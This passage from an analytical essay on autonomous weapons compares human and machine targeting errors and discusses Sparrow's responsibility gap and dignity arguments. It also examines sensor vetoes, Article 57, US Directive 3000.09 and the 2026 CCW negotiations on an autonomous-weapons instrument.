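The weapons have a lower overall error rate than the crews even though they do worse in both places, an example of Simpson's paradox. An air force that looked only at the last column might assign attacks in towns to the weapons and double the error rate there. A fair test would give people and weapons the same targets and the same chance to look at them.

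It would also include every realistic way of making the attack. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the headquarters. A small autonomous drone with a gun would recognise uniforms reliably but weapons less reliably, and would probably kill three to five civilians by mistaking mops for rifles or telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the law would require the attacker to use the drone, because it would be expected to kill fewer civilians.

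If those are the only choices, Wood is right that the drone is better. But a person could watch through the same drone's camera and approve each shot, and would probably notice a cleaner's mop. The attackers might also wait until the cleaners and secretaries had gone home. Wood's example supports letting the drone decide only if walls or jamming would cut the link to that person and the attack can't wait. Otherwise, it shows that a small gun is more precise than a large bomb, whether a person or the drone aims the gun.

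### Surrender, wounds and proportionality

A good enough sensor can detect some of the facts that make an attack unlawful. Wood points out that fighters who want to surrender must express it clearly, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands or a white flag. He says that software can recognise such gestures reliably and that some autonomous platforms can already do so. This is a good answer to critics who think a machine would need to understand intentions. But the software helps only if the weapon has a suitable camera and enough time to use it. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon's submunitions search only for vehicles and have at most eight seconds to find one.

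A wounded fighter is harder to recognise. The law protects people who "should be recognized" as unable to defend themselves, and a man lying still beside a rifle may be unconscious or taking aim. In 2013 Arkin listed this problem among the profound technical challenges. Wood replies that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. It requires an infantryman in a trench to notice wounds that a pilot overhead could not, so it would require less of a weapon that detects less.

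That may be correct as law, but it fits badly with the claim that targeting decisions should be left to sensors because they detect more. A drone hovering a few metres from a man should be compared with an infantryman, who might hear the man screaming. If the drone attacks from a great height, the pilot's standard may be fair, but the drone no longer has the advantage of a close view. Anyone who defends replacing the pilot because a drone can get a closer view therefore can't excuse the drone's mistakes by holding it to the standard of a distant pilot.

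Fighters without uniforms raise a similar difficulty. Wood suggests that a cautious weapon could treat each person as a civilian until that person visibly took part in the fighting, for instance by aiming a rifle at friendly troops. It would not recognise lookouts or people directing mortar fire by telephone as fighters. Because the weapon can let an enemy fire on it first, this is one of the more promising uses of Arkin's idea, provided commanders accept losing weapons and letting targets escape.

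Proportionality also depends on military advantage, which no sensor measures. In Wood's example, the advantage justifies up to 20 civilian deaths, and a person has to work out that limit beforehand. The drone could enforce the limit but could not detect when it was out of date. If the enemy's commanders had moved to another building an hour earlier, the advantage might no longer justify even one death, although the rooms would still contain people in uniform.

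### One fault in every copy

Two forces can have the same average error rate but very different risks of disaster. Suppose each makes 1,000 attacks, of which an average of 10 are wrongful. In the first force, 1,000 pilots each have an independent 1% chance of making a mistake. The number of wrongful attacks will almost always be between 2 and 20.

In the second force, every weapon runs the same software. There is a 90% chance that it works perfectly in this war, and a 10% chance that a common local lorry resembles one of its targets so closely that 10% of the attacks are wrongful. The average number of wrongful attacks is still 10, but the likely totals are zero and about 100, and the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 30.

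Testing might not expose the fault, because the lorry may not have been on the test range. An enemy who discovered the fault could also trigger it deliberately. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* lists failures "cascading at machine speed" among the military concerns about these weapons. Speed matters because a commander who learns of the tenth wrongful attack can still prevent the other 90, unless all the weapons are already in the air.

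Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. Pilots may share a bad map, a misleading briefing or the same poor training, as Patriot crews did. Engineers can also correct a fault in every copy of a program much faster than an air force can retrain 1,000 pilots. Shared software is therefore not a decisive objection, but it is a reason to introduce a weapon in small numbers, keep different versions in use, and limit how many weapons can attack before someone has examined the first results.

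### The responsibility gap

Even a weapon with a very low error rate will sometimes kill the wrong people. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an artificially intelligent weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. He considers the designers, the commanding officer and the machine. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, so they may not have intended or foreseen the choice that led to the crime. Blaming the officer would sometimes mean blaming a person for something they couldn't control. Nobody can punish the machine. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's argument the classic statement of the "responsibility gap".

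Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using the weapon is unethical if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. A perfect sensor would eliminate mistaken killings, but his condition would still apply because it covers all deaths in war, including those of soldiers and of civilians killed in a proportionate attack.

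The main reply is that commanders remain answerable. Wood argues that an autonomous weapon, like a missile, carries out a process that a person started and doesn't itself act in the legal or philosophical sense, so its results trace back to that person's choice. Arkin would hold scientists, manufacturers and policymakers accountable as well as commanders and soldiers. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

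This reply works well for the SMArt 155. Gunners who fire it along a road full of civilian lorries know roughly what it may hit, and they are responsible for taking that risk. A commander who launched a weapon with an unknown error rate would also be responsible, because the launch itself would be reckless. The responsibility gap remains when everyone has tested and used the weapon carefully and it still does something nobody could have expected. Armed forces already treat a jammed fin as an accident of this kind.

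A government could narrow the gap further by requiring a named senior officer to accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapon does. Someone would then have to explain the deaths and compensate the families, though it might be unfair to punish the officer as a criminal. Human control doesn't guarantee punishment either, as the strike on the train at Grdelica showed. And if autonomous weapons killed 50 civilians where people would have killed 100, following Sparrow's principle would mean another 50 deaths so that someone could be blamed. The gap is a good reason to demand careful authorisation, but it doesn't seem a strong enough reason to give up a large and well-proven saving of lives.

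### Death by a machine's classification

The argument from dignity applies even if the weapon makes no errors. It begins with Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object. A machine that kills a man because his image matches a profile cannot understand that he has a life to lose. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who argue that a robot programmed to kill people treats its victim as "merely an object". Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly thought such killing fails to respect people's intrinsic value. *Non conscious on conscious violence* quotes his phrase "death by algorithm".

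*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends putting this argument first because better technology can't overcome it. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) also considered what soldiers owe their enemies, and argued that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the people they attack, or even convey disrespect.

Critics reply that ordinary weapons are no more respectful. An unguided shell kills whoever is in the trench, without anyone considering them individually. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow's paper of the same name, argues that there is no real distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones, and that using autonomous weapons can be consistent with respect if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* questions whether "dehumanizing" war would be so bad if it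 made war less cruel. Amanda Sharkey (2018) advises against relying on dignity alone to argue against autonomous weapons, because other weapons also compromise it.

The comparison with shells is a serious problem for the dignity argument. A soldier gets more individual attention from a drone that checks whether he is surrendering than from a shell, so it is odd to say that only the drone violates his dignity. Mines are a less convenient example for the argument's critics. The cluster munitions treaty welcomes the broad international support for prohibiting anti-personnel mines, so a weapon's long use doesn't make it acceptable. But governments banned mines largely because they harm civilians, which is a different objection from dignity.

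The dignity argument is most persuasive against weapons that select individual people. A submunition that hits a tank has classified a vehicle, and the crew die much as they would from a shell. Wood's drone would shoot a cleaner because it had classified him as someone to kill, so he would have more reason than the tank crew to object to how he was chosen. His family might still prefer the drone if the alternative was a bomb that would certainly have killed him. A human decision may not satisfy the dignity argument either, if the person spends 20 seconds approving a name from a list.

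### Letting the sensor only refuse

As a compromise, a person could choose the target and the weapon's sensor could be allowed only to stop the attack. For example, a pilot could aim a bomb at a lorry, and the bomb would turn away if it detected a bus or a crowd. The pilot would still make the decision to kill, so this avoids most of the objections about responsibility and dignity. A sensor built to detect people might have stopped the bombs at Korisa, and one that recognised trains could have reacted faster than the operator at Grdelica. The attack on Amiriyah would still have gone ahead, because the bombs could not have detected anyone inside the shelter.

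The value of letting the sensor veto attacks depends on how often the person is wrong. Suppose a force plans 2,000 attacks, 100 of them against the wrong target. If the sensor blocks 95% of the wrongful attacks and mistakenly blocks 10% of the lawful ones, it prevents 95 wrongful attacks and 190 lawful ones. The veto is worthwhile if a wrongful attack is more than twice as bad as a failure to carry out a lawful one. It usually will be if the target is a lorry that the force can attack tomorrow instead.

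The same veto could be disastrous in a defensive weapon. If an interceptor mistakes an incoming missile for an airliner and does not engage it, the crew of the ship it is defending may die. Soldiers about to be overrun could also die if a bomb meant to save them diverts. Someone would have to answer for those deaths, so a veto can create its own responsibility gap.

Aborting a strike after release is also risky because the bomb still has to land somewhere. A bomb that avoids a bus may hit a house, unless the crew chose a safe place for it beforehand. The cluster munitions treaty deals with a version of this problem by requiring self-destruction and self-deactivation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017), experts say that self-destruct features reduce but do not eliminate unexploded submunitions. A veto before release avoids both dangers, but it can't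 protect a bus that arrives while the bomb is falling.

An enemy who knows what stops a weapon from attacking can exploit it by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries or parking missile launchers beside schools. Deptula faced a similar problem when he commanded the force that patrolled northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999. Iraqi troops had put anti-aircraft weapons near legally protected places, so he had his crews attack the weapons with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and do much less damage nearby. A fixed veto might have protected the Iraqi weapons every time, but a person could look for another lawful way to destroy them.

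Pilots may also take less care if they expect the sensor to catch their mistakes. With a sensor that blocks 95% of wrongful attacks, their mistakes would have to increase twentyfold to cancel the benefit. But if the sensor blocks only half, as it might when civilian and military lorries look alike, twice as many mistakes would cancel it. Crews would need to understand that the sensor doesn't confirm a target just by failing to block the attack.

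Arkin mentions that armed forces may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders, and commanders would probably insist on being able to overrule a veto. This makes sense for a ship under attack, where the captain could switch the veto off in advance. But if any pilot could switch it off with one button, the veto would be least likely to stop a pilot as sure of his target as Schmidt was at Tarnak Farm. If a second person had to look at what the sensor had detected and agree to the override, they might notice the mistake.

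## What law, military policy and treaty proposals demand of people

Existing law would allow a sensor veto of this kind but does not require one. The duty to take precautions in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol applies to people, and most of its requirements apply before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

### Article 57 and the power to cancel

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. It doesn't define "feasible", but the protocol on incendiary weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) defines it as practicable or practically possible, given the humanitarian and military considerations at the time. People planning a strike on a lorry must therefore make every practicable check on what it is carrying, but they don't have to be certain.

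The duty to cancel is less clear about who must act. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or the civilian harm would be excessive, but the wording doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent or who must cancel. It is therefore open to dispute whether a person must be able to cancel an attack after launch.

On the narrow reading, the duty binds only people who learn the truth while they can still act on it. Nobody can recall an artillery shell or an unguided bomb, and the governments that wrote the article did not mean to ban either. On the wide reading, an attacker must keep some means of learning the truth and acting on it, because otherwise a force could escape the duty by buying weapons that send no information back. Supporters of the wide reading can also cite the article's requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians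 throughout military operations. Their case is stronger against searching munitions than against bombs. A JDAM dropped from 30,000 feet lands in less than a minute, while a munition that searches for half an hour leaves about forty times as long for the facts to change.

How a searching munition's targets can be verified, and by whom, depends on when the attack begins. If it begins at launch, a commander has to verify the targets before anyone knows which vehicles the munition will select, and can do so only by checking the area and the class of target. If it begins when the munition selects a lorry, no person has decided on that particular attack, and nobody who could verify the target has a duty to do so. The first interpretation is more workable because it leaves somebody responsible for the check.

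The narrow reading of the sentence on cancelling seems right, since the wide one would cast doubt on ordinary artillery. But the duty to choose suitable means can lead to a result similar to the wide reading's. Suppose a force has two searching munitions, one with a radio link and one without, and civilians may drive into the area. If using the link is feasible and would reduce the expected harm, the force should choose the munition that has it. If it has only the munition without a link, it may have to shrink the search or give up the attack.

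### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, annotates the 2023 version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The revision left unchanged the central requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which applies to the weapon's design. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must, under a separate sentence, use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

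Pentagon policy requires human judgement in the use of force. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, takes this to mean that a person must make an informed decision before force is used. His office at the Pentagon wrote the policy's 2023 revision, and he says it deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". In one of his examples, a commander authorises force and an operator launches a missile at enemy aircraft. After launch, the missile switches on its seeker, finds a target with image-recognition software and attacks it, and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz thinks the commander and operator have supplied the judgement the policy requires. He adds that the American government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

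The 2023 text is more detailed than the 2012 one about what the weapon may do after that decision. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field weapons that have no limits on time and place. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so an hour's search of a whole province could comply if the commander intended it.

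The revision also defines the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not just a class of target or a model of tank.

People also have to understand the weapon. Its controls must show clearly what the operator has to do and what the system will do, and training must cover the limits of its autonomy in realistic conditions. In 2003, an officer's order to ready Patriot launchers was enough to fire them, and clearer controls might have helped that officer. Other changes made the policy less strict. Testing previously had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, but now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission.

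Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Four kinds of weapon can skip this review:

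- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision and only against equipment
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, also under supervision and only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming

An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This is one of the directive's better safeguards, because a munition's share of correct attacks can fall sharply when it moves from a desert to a busy road. If LOCAAS had been approved for use against missile launchers in open country, using it against lorries near towns should have required another review. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process in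 cases of urgent military need, and under the 2023 wording any one of the reviewing officials can request a waiver.

According to Horowitz, the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and doesn't regulate research or prototypes. It doesn't rule out even a weapon meant to select individual people, though such a weapon would have to pass the senior review and a legal one. He thinks it would be much harder to show that this kind of weapon works than one aimed at ships or aircraft.

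These provisions are from the 2023 text. The Pentagon's deadline for updating the policy was September 2026, so a newer version may have changed some of them.

### The elements that governments agreed in September 2026

The CCW's group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on "elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted the elements by consensus. The official date is 4 September, but governments reached agreement in the early hours of 5 September, after the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had stopped the clock the evening before. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding.

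The elements apply to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A few hours before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood this description, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Coverage depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon is not covered merely because it attacks a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. It is covered if they name only a class of targets and the system chooses among its members. The American directive makes almost the same distinction.

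The elements are vaguer about what people must do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said that states should achieve this by, among other measures:

- having a person assess the legal obligations
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention
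- making sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself

A munition with no radio link could comply with the last measure if it had a self-destruct device, so the draft did not require anyone to be able to call off an attack after launch.

By September the wording had changed. The chair describes the adopted requirement as "control and human judgment" in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The Turkish delegate had used the same word order. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked on 4 September for "human" to apply to both control and judgement. Its concern is reasonable, because a government could argue that software may supply the control as long as a person exercised judgement earlier.

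The requirement to understand the weapon also became weaker. Under the December draft, states would have had to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's abilities, limits and likely effects. The new draft required only that these things can be understood, because understanding is difficult to ensure, the chair explained on 3 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, another automatic transcript). The new draft also dropped a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing. Switzerland called what was left a minimum basis and warned against cutting any more.

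More cuts followed within two days. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and some other governments for weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only the law of war, whereas earlier drafts covered international law in general. According to Reuters, the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. The text still describes human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law, and it restricts systems that cannot comply.

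Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye, which is not a party to the First Additional Protocol, stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It reads them as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person authorised beforehand.

### What the Red Cross wanted

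In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about the July draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the draft's elements a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. It asked governments to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control, as well as the requirements for predictability and reliability, but governments later deleted those requirements.

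The ICRC also wanted two additions that would limit which targets people may leave to a machine. One would ban autonomous weapons that react to the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the treaty that bans those mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not be likely to attack civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that police, criminals and armed groups might also acquire such weapons.

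The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Some other objects are lawful targets only because of how an armed force is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank doesn't change status in this way, so a person's decision to attack one is much more likely to still be right an hour later. The restriction is a better safeguard for a searching munition than a general demand for human judgement, because it limits how much the commander has to predict.

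Neither addition appears in the chair's summary of what governments adopted. The elements leave governments to work out how much judgement and control the law requires, while the ICRC would prohibit some attacks however carefully a commander had planned them.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The elements went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to give governments one year to negotiate a binding protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

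The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could block the proposal. Russia had said at the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules either. Khaama Press also lists Israel as an opponent. LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, although both sides in its current war have reasons to make their drones more autonomous.

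Support for a treaty had grown. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, or about 55% of its members. The Turkish broadcaster A News gives Stop Killer Robots' count at the conference as more than 95, while LB.ua reports over 100.

The compromise gave the group of experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group is to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, together with other possible measures, and to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, described this as the launch of an international instrument. According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

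Thöni's description is fair, because the earlier mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while this one covers the instrument itself. The mandate's subject may cause trouble for the ICRC, because opponents of its ban on targeting people can say that the ban goes beyond applying existing law and is therefore outside the experts' task. Supporters would have to rely on the mandate's phrase about other measures, and the same consensus rule will apply in 2028.

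The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. Its resolution of the previous year had asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to A News. The resolution cannot oblige states to negotiate, and the instrument it calls for would not necessarily be binding. States that want a treaty could still write one without the objectors, as governments did with cluster munitions, but it would not bind the states that stayed out. Those might include the states whose armed forces have the most advanced autonomous weapons.

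### The two weapons under each text

The table shows how the texts apply to a laser-guided bomb that a pilot steers to a chosen lorry, and to a munition with no radio link that spends an hour searching a road for army lorries. The conclusions are inferences from the texts' wording, and those on the elements rely partly on drafts.

| Text | Laser-guided bomb | Searching munition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Allowed after a feasible check of the lorry, but the operator must steer the bomb away if a bus appears in time | Allowed only if checks of the road and the class of target are good enough for everything it may attack |
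| Directive 3000.09 | Outside the policy, because an operator guides it by hand | Allowed after both senior reviews or a waiver, within set limits of time and area |
| September 2026 elements | Not covered, because a person selects the target | Covered, and acceptable if people can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires |
| ICRC proposals | Not covered | Not allowed if it may attack lorries that are military only because of their use |

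None of the newer rules cover the laser-guided bomb, because a person selects the lorry as its target. If the pilot has misidentified the lorry, only the ordinary law of war protects the people inside. It is sensible for texts about autonomy to leave such mistakes to that law, but the new rules would therefore have made no difference at Tarnak Farm.

The ICRC's proposal would limit the searching munition to objects that are military objectives by nature, so its effect depends on what the munition's sensor can distinguish. A lorry built for an army probably qualifies, but a commercial lorry carrying shells is a target only because of its use. A sensor that measures shape cannot tell them apart if both are the same model, so in practice the proposal would confine the munition to targets such as tanks. The American directive has no such rule, and its reviewers could approve a search for lorries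 if they thought the risk to other traffic acceptable.

Giving the munition a radio link and a supervisor would not change its category under the directive or the elements, because it could still select and attack a lorry by itself. It would still need the senior review, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. But the link would make the duty under Article 57 to cancel an attack much more demanding, because a supervisor who saw a school bus on the screen would have to stop the attack.
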